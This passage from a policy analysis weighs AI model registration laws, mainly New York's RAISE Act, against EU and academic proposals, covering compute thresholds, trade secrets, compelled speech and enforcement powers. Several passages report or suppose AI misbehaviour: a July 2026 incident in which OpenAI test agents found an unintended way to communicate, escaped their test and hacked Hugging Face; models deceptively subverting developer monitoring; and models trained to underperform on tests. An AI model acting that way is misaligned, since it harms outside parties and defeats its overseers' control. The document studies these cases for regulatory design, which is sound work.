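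Brookings (2026) reports that the inventories have since grown to more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies. However, it still calls for better inventories in its full study, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

Lawrence and colleagues blame vague instructions and a shortage of staff and expertise more than any wish to hide things. Vague instructions should be less of a problem for AI registration, because "more than 10^26 operations" is much clearer than "AI", even though people dispute what to count. The shortage of expertise is likely to be worse, because officials would be judging somebody else's technology.

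One of their recommendations, that the law specify how to interpret a failure to respond, applies directly to a registration bill. A company missing from New York's register may be exempt, unaware of the law or evading it. A bill could require every company above the revenue floor that trains general-purpose models to file either a full entry or a one-line declaration that it is below the compute threshold. Failing to file would then be a violation, and a false declaration would be much harder to excuse as an oversight.

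### Filings that are wrong

Officials usually discover a false filing by comparing it with something else. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared journal articles on 94 late-stage trials with the sponsors' entries on ClinicalTrials.gov. Leading medical journals had published the articles between January 2016 and June 2017. The comparison covered the patients, the treatment, the main result and serious side effects. In 74% of the trials, at least one of these items differed or was reported in a way that made comparison impossible.

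That figure overstates the problem, since many of the differences were small. But in 20 trials the main result did not match, and in 19 of those the two sources gave different results for the same measure. Nobody could tell from the comparison which source was right. These sponsors were probably more careful than most, because they had both filed results and published in a prestigious journal.

A registration bill is therefore easier to enforce if it asks for information that somebody else also holds. The table lists some possible checks.

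| Item in the filing | What officials could compare it with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and offices | Company registers and securities filings | Reveals nothing about the model |
| Number of parameters | The published file, if the weights are open | A closed model has no public file |
| Training compute | Bills for rented chips, or records of the developer's own | The chips may have done other work |
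| Training data | The developer's internal records | Officials would have to inspect them |
| Test results | The same tests, run again | The developer could supply a different version of the model |

Most items on New York's statutory list are easy to verify but give little information about the technology. McKernon and colleagues propose a list that would be far more informative but also far harder to check.

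Even the compute figure is difficult to confirm. Suppose a laboratory rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, but training never reaches full speed. At 30% of the peak, the total is 9.3 × 10^25, just below New York's threshold, and at 50% it is 1.6 × 10^26, well above it. A regulator couldn't tell from the rental bill alone whether the laboratory must file. The regulator could still detect a gross lie, such as a claim of 10^25 operations, because the chips would have to have run at about 3% of their peak or spent most of their time on something else.

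Researchers outside the company have less information. To estimate a closed model's training compute, they need either the number of chips and the length of the run, or the number of parameters and training tokens. If the developer publishes none of these, researchers have to infer compute from performance, which distillation and reinforcement learning have made a poor guide. If an estimate of 10^26 operations could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26.

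This uncertainty matters little for deciding whether the best-known laboratories must register, since they would find it hard to claim that they had never trained a large model. It matters more for checking what they file. When nobody has a good independent estimate for a closed model, officials who want to forecast the next generation must either trust the developer's figure or inspect the training records.

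Guha and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the staff or legal authority for such inspections. They point to American food labels, which federal agencies stopped checking by random sampling years ago. In 1994, the GAO concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

A short register is easier to police. If it had 20 entries and officials audited four at random each year, a false entry would have a 20% chance of being audited in the first year and a 49% chance within three years. The auditors would need access to internal records, however, because otherwise they would have only the developer's word that the entry was true.

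Selective reporting is harder to catch than a false number, because every statement in the filing may be true. A developer that runs ten safety tests could report only the seven that went well. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their tests before running them, as is done for clinical trials, including the test data, the measures and the procedure. Officials would then see that three results were missing. Psychiatric and neurological drug trials offer some support for this. Before the 2007 law covered them, 10 of the 29 trials with unfavourable or unclear results went unpublished. Afterwards there were only six such trials, and all six were published.

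### Staying just outside the duty

The best-known example of a company designing around a technical threshold involves US export controls. The United States banned sales to China of chips above a certain performance level, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed one that fell below the limit because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Guha and colleagues call the result a game of "cat and mouse". According to the press reports they cite, the new chip dates from November 2022, and the government tightened the rules in response about 11 months later, in October 2023.

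Nvidia's replacement for its banned chip is only one case, and officials easily noticed it because Nvidia advertised it, whereas a developer that stops training just below a threshold has no reason to announce it. But the new chip had as much computing power as the banned one, and likewise a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid registration would be nearly as powerful as one just above the threshold.

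Few developers would weaken a model just to avoid registering it. On the assumptions used earlier, registration in New York costs about $1.15 million a year, while cutting a training run from 2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 means giving up about $56 million of computing. The incentive is stronger than this comparison suggests, because a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 escapes the whole RAISE Act, including the safety framework and incident reports. Even so, a company could stay below the threshold more cheaply by changing how it counts its computing. It might leave out a discarded run or have an unconnected firm do the final stage of training, which would lower its total without making the model any worse.

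Officials could check statistically whether developers are keeping models just below the registration threshold of 10^26 operations. The forecasts by Kumar and Manning imply about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2026. If those models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, two or three would fall above 9 × 10^25. Finding ten there would suggest that developers were deliberately staying under the threshold. But a register that starts at 10^26 would contain no data on these models, so a bill would need a second, lower threshold for this test, perhaps at 5 × 10^25, above which developers report only the model's name and compute.

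If the duty to register depends on test scores, a developer can train its model to score badly. Guha and colleagues warn that scores can also be too high, because a model trained on most of the web may have seen the test questions. Officials could catch some errors of both kinds by retesting the model with unpublished questions, if they had access to it.

### Whether failing to register shows where to look

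Critics object that only honest developers will register, so the government will learn most about the companies it has least reason to worry about. Hadfield and colleagues largely accept the premise and expect that most or all of those who comply will mean no harm. They reply with the sorting argument mentioned earlier, that a developer that evades even a minimal requirement may deserve law enforcement's attention.

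The answer works only if officials have another way to find large models. Suppose 20 developers are above the threshold and 18 register. The register doesn't help officials distinguish the other two from the thousands of companies that have no duty to file. Now suppose cloud companies report every customer that rented enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, and their list has 60 names, including all 20 developers. That list narrows the search from thousands of companies to 60, and removing the 18 registered developers narrows it to 42. If the cloud companies could exclude customers that were plainly running finished models rather than training new ones, their list might shrink to 25 names, leaving seven companies to investigate after the registered developers are removed.

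The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have supplied a similar check, because it covered large computing clusters as well as training runs. A cluster at its threshold of 10^20 operations a second, running at 40% of peak, would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. If officials had a report of such a cluster but not of a model, they would know whom to ask. This check is strongest when the developer rents its chips, since the cloud company has little reason to lie for a customer. A laboratory with its own data centre would file both reports, and officials would need chip sales or electricity records to contradict it. New York's register has no equivalent requirement to report clusters.

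Customers are the other possible source. McKernon and colleagues propose a searchable public list, a unique identifier for each model and digital certificates like those that browsers use to check websites. They compare the duty to check that a model is registered with the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Such checks would probably work against a company that wants to sell to banks and hospitals, but not against one that uses its model only internally or sells it to criminals. A certificate shows that a model of that name is on the register, but not that the developer is using that model to answer a customer's questions.

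Failure to register is also an unreliable sign of bad intentions. The 30 sponsors that never met a clinical trial deadline included Boston Children's Hospital and the University of Minnesota. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helps to enforce the rules, had a poor record with its own trials. The Scientist's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* reports that a later federal inquiry found late or missing results in about half of the trials NIH funded in 2019 and 2020. Talebi and colleagues mention staff turnover, a lack of dedicated staff and ignorance of the rules as obstacles to good reporting. Twenty large drug companies met every requirement, although Congress created the database because of allegations that drug companies had hidden unfavourable evidence.

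In that field, compliance seems to have reflected how well organised sponsors were more than how honest they were. The same might be true of an AI register. A missing entry would still be a good reason for officials to contact the developer, but weak grounds for suspecting a crime.

### What hedge funds suggest about honest filing

The best evidence that registration itself makes companies more truthful comes from hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions. Colleen Honigsberg, one of Guha's co-authors, studied them in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance* (2019). As Guha and colleagues summarise it, funds misreported less once they had to register and disclose information, even without regulatory enforcement, because the requirements led them to change their internal governance.

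The effect on governance could plausibly extend to AI. A laboratory that must submit a compute figure twice a year will probably make someone responsible for calculating it, and that person may find mistakes that nobody had looked for. But financial reporting has a check that AI lacks, because a fund that exaggerates its profits will eventually have to pay clients who want to withdraw their money. Nothing similar may ever expose a laboratory that exaggerates the quality of its safety tests.

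The hedge funds also had sophisticated clients who could use what the funds disclosed. Hadfield, McKernon and their colleagues would keep most of a model's entry confidential, so customers could confirm that the entry existed but could not challenge its contents. Christensen, Hail and Leuz, whom Guha and colleagues also cite, found that the benefits of new accounting rules were concentrated in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. A confidential AI register looks more like the accounting case, because only officials would read it and its accuracy would depend on how often they checked it.

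## Trade secrets, security and compelled speech

Even an accurate register can do harm if the wrong people read it. A public register may reveal trade secrets to competitors and help criminals find useful models. If only officials can read the entries, the public learns nothing new, and the government holds sensitive material in a single collection that spies and hackers will want. American developers may also object that requiring them to describe their models at all is unconstitutional compelled speech.

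### What a leak of each item would reveal

A full list of training data would show competitors which publishers and data suppliers a developer pays, and would tell copyright owners whom to sue. A summary carries much less risk. California has required developers to publish one since January 2026, under AB 2013. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without apparent difficulty. A summary would also meet most of a regulator's needs. An official worried about biological weapons would learn more from one direct question about virus genomes than from a long general description.

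Officials have little use for the details of a model's architecture, but a competitor could copy them. A method that halved the computing needed for a run of 10^26 operations would save about $28 million at the price assumed earlier, and if it leaked, every developer could make the same saving, including careless ones. The high-level description that McKernon and colleagues propose should be enough for officials.

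A compute figure can reveal other details about a model. If a leaked entry shows that a developer used 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train a standard model with 500 billion parameters, anyone can calculate that it used about 80 trillion tokens. McKernon and colleagues worry that such details could encourage developers to race each other and neglect safety. A range, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, would usually show which legal duties apply, but a government that wants to forecast the next generation of models needs the exact figure.

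Leaked security information could do more direct damage. McKernon and colleagues warn that revealing where data centres are and who has access to a model could expose those sites and people to theft, sabotage or other harm. A regulator rarely needs these details on file. The register entry could name the security standard the company follows and the date of its last independent check, while the security plans stay at the company, where an inspector can read them.

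Evaluation results are the hardest item to summarize. A full report on a biological-weapons test might include the prompts that got past the model's refusals. Officials could spot a problem from a score alone, but they would need to see the questions and answers to judge the quality of the test. A leak of the full report would be worse for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot fix copies that other people hold.

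The harm depends on how much the model adds to what is already public. In a widely reported exercise at MIT, chatbots within an hour gave students without scientific training pointers towards causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. However, that comparison involved chatbots from 2023, and test results for a much stronger model could contain information that is not in any encyclopedia.

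### Who may read the register

McKernon and colleagues would make the list of registered models public but let only approved officials read the rest of the register. They compare this with REACH, the European chemicals scheme, which makes a chemical's classification and labelling public but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential.

They add that a private register would be easier to set up, because it would meet less resistance from laboratories and less public scrutiny. Less resistance would help a legislator who is short of votes, but the lack of scrutiny is a drawback, since nobody outside government could tell whether officials had ignored an alarming entry. Outsiders sometimes find what officials and companies miss. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point out that the public knows about child sexual abuse material in a widely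 used image dataset only because outside researchers could inspect the data.

An agency could publish yearly totals instead, such as the number of registered models and their combined compute. But totals offer little protection when there are few registrants. If only two companies had registered, either could subtract its own compute from the total to find its rival's.

Oregon tried a compromise in a 2018 law that requires drug manufacturers to report on prices to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports but must withhold anything that qualifies as a trade secret, unless the public interest requires its release. By May 2020, companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, according to a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, 2025). The industry's trade association,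 PhRMA, put the total number of claims above 10,500 by December 2023. The agency had never published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret, so in practice the companies decided what stayed private.

An AI register would receive far fewer confidentiality claims, and a bill can avoid most disputes over them by listing in advance which items are public. The bill also needs to exempt the confidential items from the state's public-records law, or a competitor may be able to obtain them through a records request.

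### One database, many secrets

Putting every developer's filing in one place adds a risk that good security can reduce but not remove. Suppose each of 15 developers has a 2% chance a year of losing its records to a thief. On average, thieves would obtain 0.3 companies' records a year. A register with a 1% chance a year of a breach would add 0.15, increasing the average by half, because a single breach would expose all 15 companies. The thief could also compare the companies' records and see who was ahead.

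Governments sometimes lose sensitive records to hackers. McKernon and colleagues cite the hack of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on American federal employees. They recommend protecting the register against physical and electronic intrusion, and suggest drawing on ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security.

The damage from a breach of the register would have limits. None of the academic proposals would require developers to submit model weights, and New York's statutory list doesn't include them, so a thief could not run any of the models. Stealing the weights from a developer would be far worse. An agency could limit the damage further by deleting security descriptions when a developer replaces them. Officials can use old compute figures for forecasting but have little use for an old security plan.

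### Sharing reports between governments

Other governments will want to see the information one government collects. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York would be well placed to start because DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

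The case for sharing depends on models that companies use internally. Narayan cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents that ran mostly on an unreleased model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Other states could not have learned much about such a model's risks from public documents about released models.

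Sharing also creates more places from which a report can leak. If ten states each kept a copy and each had a 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be almost 10%. Having officials read a single stored copy on a shared platform would avoid much of this added risk. A harder problem is that another state's public-records law might require the release of a report that New York would have withheld. A bill could deal with this by allowing the agency to share filings only with agencies that can legally give them the same protection.

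McKernon and colleagues also want countries to share information with each other, partly so they can respond together to an emergency. Developers would have more reason to object to this, because a foreign government might use the information to help a competing company in its own country.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. PhRMA argued that Oregon would be taking its members' property whenever the state published one of their trade secrets in the public interest.

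The Ninth Circuit rejected this challenge to the law as a whole in August 2025. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on another point but agreed with this result. He reasoned that companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception. By that reasoning, developers would have a stronger claim against a state that promised permanent confidentiality and later published their filings than against one that reserved the power to publish from the start. But developers may write more guardedly if the state reserves that power.

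xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, made a similar claim when it sued California over AB 2013. Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown what made its own distinctive. He criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Mondaq considers the law's application to older systems worth watching, because their developers had no warning when they built them that they would have to describe the data. A register limited to future models would avoid that complaint.

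### Facts, opinions and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a law requiring a company to publish information about its products regulates the company's speech. Courts judge such laws by one of three standards, two of which apply to commercial speech. Commercial speech includes advertising and, according to some courts, other information about products on sale.

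| Standard | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The usual standard for laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which governments rarely manage to show |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
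| *Zauderer* review | Commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, which most disclosure laws satisfy |

The compelled speech objection therefore depends heavily on what the developer must say. A developer that must publish an assessment of whether its model spreads harmful ideas has to take a position in a public argument, perhaps in terms the government chose, whereas one that tells an agency how many parameters its model has is only giving that agency a fact.

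The Ninth Circuit has been much harsher toward laws that compel opinions. In 2024 it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other politically charged material. It also blocked a law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children, since it required companies to give opinions about harmful content. But in 2019 it upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines.

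A statement can count as controversial on scientific as well as political grounds. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Researchers also disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so a law requiring developers to warn the public that their models could cause a catastrophe might be struck down too.

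### Oregon's drug reports

Oregon's law resembles a register more than a warning label does, because drug manufacturers send their reports to an agency. The Ninth Circuit treated the reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular drugs on sale. It held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny, so it did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* standard applied.

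Judge Bea dissented on the requirement to explain a price increase, which in his view compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny. But he accepted the requirements to report a drug's name, price, time on the market, total sales revenue and highest foreign prices. All three judges therefore accepted a duty to report basic facts to an agency, which is encouraging for a register largely limited to such facts.

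Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an article in the legal newsletter *Part of the Appeal*, concludes that in the Ninth Circuit a reporting requirement faces strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) describes the ruling as applying intermediate scrutiny to every government reporting requirement that concerns a specific product. PhRMA wants the justices to take the case, so it has a reason to make the ruling sound sweeping. In June 2026 the Court asked the federal government whether to take the case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

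### xAI's challenge to California

AB 2013 requires a summary covering twelve topics, including the sources and size of the training data and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work. xAI asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law while the case continued, and Judge Bernal refused in March 2026.

The judge held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models. He thought they might well be factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has used that test mainly for misleading advertising. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as saying it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. But he found "a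 distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law required too much.

xAI also complained that the law was too vague, because its list of topics was not exhaustive. Judge Bernal thought that a non-exhaustive list was probably clear enough. This gives some support to New York's open-ended requirement that developers supply whatever information DIGIT requires. The support is limited, because California's list at least shows what sort of information belongs in the summary, while New York's wording leaves additions to an agency.

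xAI appealed. A Ninth Circuit panel appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026 and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, supported California on this point. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argued that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

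### How the rulings apply to a register

No court appears to have ruled on an AI register yet. New York's register does not take effect until January 2027, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind federal courts in New York.

Keeping a register confidential helps protect trade secrets but may make it harder to defend against a free-speech claim. Judge Bernal upheld California's law for now because it informs customers, which a confidential filing would not do. A state would have to rely on another interest, such as public safety, and show that officials actually use the information. The state would also find it harder to describe a filing as commercial speech if it concerned a model the company never sold.

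The names, owners and offices in New York's register entries are facts about a company, so a compelled-speech challenge to them would probably be weak. The quarterly summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to challenge, because they involve judgment and resemble the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit rejected. New York could reply that assessing whether a model helps someone build a weapon does not require a company to judge other people's speech. A drafter could make a challenge less likely to succeed by asking what tests a developer ran and what happened, instead of whether it considers the model safe.

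Drafters should also plan for a court striking down part of the law. In the Oregon litigation, PhRMA's free-speech arguments at that stage concerned only the duty to explain price increases, but the district court struck down the whole reporting requirement for existing drugs because the state had been slow to argue that the rest could remain in force without that duty. The appeals court reversed that decision 18 months later. A bill can lower the risk by providing that if a court strikes down one item on the form, developers must still file the others.

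## What the government can do with what it learns

Critics who find registration too weak object that information reduces harm only if somebody understands it, has the legal power to act on it and can act in time. For example, a developer might file its test results on time, and they might show that its new model helps novices make biological weapons. Filing them makes nobody safer if the official who reads them can only add them to a database.

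Guha and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI regulation in general. They ask whether companies could comply with a rule, and whether compliance would be reasonably likely to reduce the harm at an acceptable cost. Rules that ignore these constraints risk becoming "window dressing" at best. They still encourage policymakers to close the gaps in what officials know about new risks, for example by collecting reports of adverse events.

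A registrar with few powers may be able to pass a filing to the police, a prosecutor or another regulator, who could then act on it. Anyone judging a bill therefore has to check what those recipients could do with a filing, as well as what the registrar could do.

### A ladder of powers

The table lists five powers from weakest to strongest, and what to look for in a bill to see whether it grants them.

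| Power | What an official can do | What to look for in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a filing | Record what the developer sends | A duty to file, a deadline and a penalty for missing it |
| Demand more | Ask questions that were not on the form | A duty to answer by a set date |
| Inspect | Examine records, premises or the model itself | A right of access and a penalty for refusing it |
| Order a correction | Make the developer change something | Whether the order can cover the model or only the filing |
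| Suspend | Stop the training, use or sale of a model | The permitted grounds, who decides, how long it lasts and how to appeal |

If a developer reports the wrong compute figure, an official can demand the right one without judging whether the model is safe. But to make the developer change the model, officials need a standard that the model fails to meet, and a law that only requires registration doesn't set one.

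The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule went no further than letting the Bureau demand more information from companies, which would have had 30 days to answer its questions. The Carnegie proposal by Hadfield and colleagues gives officials few powers besides penalties for bad filings, which include deregistration. An official with mild doubts about a filing would have to ignore them or threaten to shut the model out of the market. A power to ask questions would be less drastic, and officials would probably use it far more often.

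Because McKernon and colleagues reject mandatory standards, their registry would give officials no grounds for ordering changes to a registered model. They expect other laws to provide those grounds if governments later want them. If a separate law required safety evaluations, for example, officials could use the registry to find the models that law covered.

Some of the registers that McKernon and colleagues cite as precedents belong to agencies with much stronger powers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a register of products containing nuclear material and regularly inspects their manufacturers. The Federal Select Agent Program, which tracks organisations that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins, inspects them to verify their disclosures and runs background checks on key staff. These examples show that registration is normal in high-risk industries, but not that a register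 is much use without inspectors.

### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had every power on the ladder over general-purpose models. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, grants them in these articles:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including the source code.
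- Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer that refuses any of these, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 refers to requests, but the fines for not complying make them close to orders. The Commission needs these powers to enforce the AI Act's substantive duties, such as evaluating models and reducing risks, which make the European scheme much more than a register.

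The Commission may find it hard to use these powers on a model that a company is still testing in its laboratory, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Critics of registration might most want the powers to apply at this stage.

### New York's powers

New York's RAISE Act gives DIGIT limited power to get more information from registrants. The office can send questions to a registrant's named contact, but section 1428, in the New York State Senate text, sets no deadline for answers and no penalty for poor ones. DIGIT can also lengthen the form, and it may consider requiring follow-up reports on safety incidents. But adopting a rule takes time, so these powers suit questions the office will ask every year, not urgent ones.

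The Act does not expressly authorize inspections of a developer or its models. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, but the New York State Senate text does not expressly require the developer to show DIGIT that version. DIGIT can penalize a developer for failing to correct false information in its disclosure statement, but it cannot order changes to a model or suspend one.

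| Power | Carnegie proposal (2023) | McKernon and colleagues (2024) | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a filing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand more | Not specified | Not specified | Only by changing the form or making a rule | Yes |
| Inspect | Not specified | Not among the main recommendations | No express power | Yes |
| Order a correction | Of the filing, through penalties | Of the filing, through fines | Of the filing, through a daily penalty | Of the filing or the model |
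| Suspend | Deregistration for a bad filing | Ban on using unregistered models | No express power | Yes |

New York's attorney general also has powers outside the RAISE Act. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets her issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so she might be able to use this section against a developer that kept violating the Act. The section would be far less useful against a developer that had met all its duties but still had a dangerous model.

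### Who enforces New York's Act

DIGIT enforces the filing requirement with a penalty of $1,000 a day, which it can impose only after giving notice and holding a hearing. The penalty also applies to a developer that fails to correct false information in its statement.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. She can do so if the developer:

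- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- breaks its own framework

The maximum penalties were once ten times as high. According to Morrison Foerster, the 2026 amendments cut them from $10 million and $30 million.

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring these cases. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she had chosen its leader and was still hiring, about six weeks before the Act takes effect. The unit will also help investigators elsewhere in her office. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has encouraged AI industry employees to report wrongdoing. Such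 reports could partly make up for the missing power to inspect, because an employee may know what a filing left out.

These penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would face no fine under that part of the Act. Members of the public can't sue under the Act either.

The consequences for a large developer that never registered are less clear. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against one. The daily penalty plainly applies. The attorney general could probably also treat the missing statement as a failure to send a required document, since section 1428 allows other penalties on top of its own. In the first year, the developer might then owe $365,000 in daily penalties, an amount equal to its unpaid share of the office's costs, and up to $1 million more. But the Act doesn't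 specify whether a statement that is missing for a year counts as one violation or several.

### How large the penalties are

The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of two developers, one just above New York's floor and one far above it. It treats a euro as worth a dollar.

| Penalty | As a share of $500 million in revenue | As a share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
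| New York's daily penalty for a full year ($365,000) | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| New York's maximum for a first violation ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York's maximum for a later violation ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| The EU's maximum fine | 3% | 3% |

The larger company takes in $365,000 in less than four minutes. A fine of that size might still make it register, since its lawyers will want to avoid a public dispute over a form that requires names and addresses. But it would do little to deter a company with a strong reason to hide something. In the EU, the larger company could be fined $1.5 billion, 500 times New York's maximum for a repeated violation.

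### Testing the objection on the July 2026 break-in

The Hugging Face break-in that Narayan cites, in which OpenAI's agents ran mostly on an unreleased model, is a useful test of what the government would have learned under each law, although neither was being enforced at the time. The break-in ended on 13 July, 20 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began and more than five months before New York's Act takes effect.

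A register triggered by deployment, as in the Carnegie proposal and the one by McKernon and colleagues, would probably not have listed the unreleased model. New York's register would have listed OpenAI, but with no information about the model or the test.

New York's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would have arrived much too late. The break-in happened on 13 July, in the quarter that ended on 30 September. National Law Review reports a 30-day deadline, so the summary would have been due on 30 October, 109 days after the break-in. It would also have covered only the developer's risk assessments, which might not have mentioned the incident.

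The duty to report within 72 hours is much faster, but it applies only to a "critical safety incident". New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) gives four kinds:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The break-in was not of this kind.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized counts. An autonomous cyberattack can be a catastrophic risk, but the definition requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing in Narayan's account suggests harm on that scale.
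- Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this kind would not have applied either.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, provided it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last kind comes closest. The agents got around the limits on their test, but it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so. The exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" probably would not apply, because a test of hacking skills is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the agents had not deceived anyone or that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York therefore might not have received a report within 72 hours, and OpenAI would have been the first to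 decide whether one was required.

California's reporting duty was already in force in July and gives developers 15 days to report. The state's law defines these incidents in almost the same words, so it leaves the same doubt.

The 72 hours would also have started when OpenAI had enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical incident had occurred, not when the break-in happened. If a developer took a week to realise what its agents had done, its report could arrive on the tenth day, which is still 99 days sooner than the quarterly summary.

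Hugging Face could have reported the break-in itself, because New York lets any member of the public report a suspected incident. But New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires DIGIT to review only the reports from developers, and DIGIT may choose whether to review those from the public.

If DIGIT had received a prompt report, it could have phoned the company's contacts and passed the report to the attorney general or another government body. It could not have ordered the company to pause the tests or secure the test environment. The public might have learned of the incident from DIGIT's annual reports, which start in January 2028 and give only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

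The registers probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in, even with complete and accurate entries. An official can't tell from a parameter count, or even from a list of planned evaluations, that agents will find a way out of a particular test. To prevent the break-in, an inspector would have had to examine the test environment beforehand and spot the flaw. The objection is therefore stronger against registration as a way to prevent accidents than as a way to help governments respond to them.

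A bill could remove much of the doubt by requiring developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to another organisation's computers, even if no one is hurt or it happens during testing. The reports would also cover near misses, so officials could learn from them before a similar failure does serious damage.

### What a register achieves without further powers

Advocates reply that officials can do a good deal with a register before they have any power to inspect or suspend, partly because they would know whom to call. McKernon and colleagues compare a model registry with company registration, which requires a company to name someone to receive legal papers so that others can sue it. Suppose a hospital can tell that AI agents attacked its computers but not whose agents they were. With a register of 15 developers, officials could phone all of them in an afternoon. They could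 do this without any special power, but might need one if a developer refused to answer.

A register can also help officials connect incidents that appear unrelated. If three banks report the same failure in products from three suppliers, a register of models and their identifiers could show that all three products use the same model. Officials can make this connection without any powers over the model, but they need reports of the failures, which companies may not provide unless the law requires it.

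New York is poorly placed to make such connections because its register lists companies instead of models. An incident report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use, but the Act doesn't require it to name the model. DIGIT could easily add a field for the model's name to its form.

McKernon and colleagues also expect officials to learn about AI by running a registry, because someone has to interpret the entries and judge the test results. This requires no extra legal powers, but it does require staff and technical material for them to read. WRFA reports that in New York, employees of the Department of Financial Services with expertise in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation are already working on the Act. They should learn more about models from the risk summaries and incident reports than from the register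 entries.

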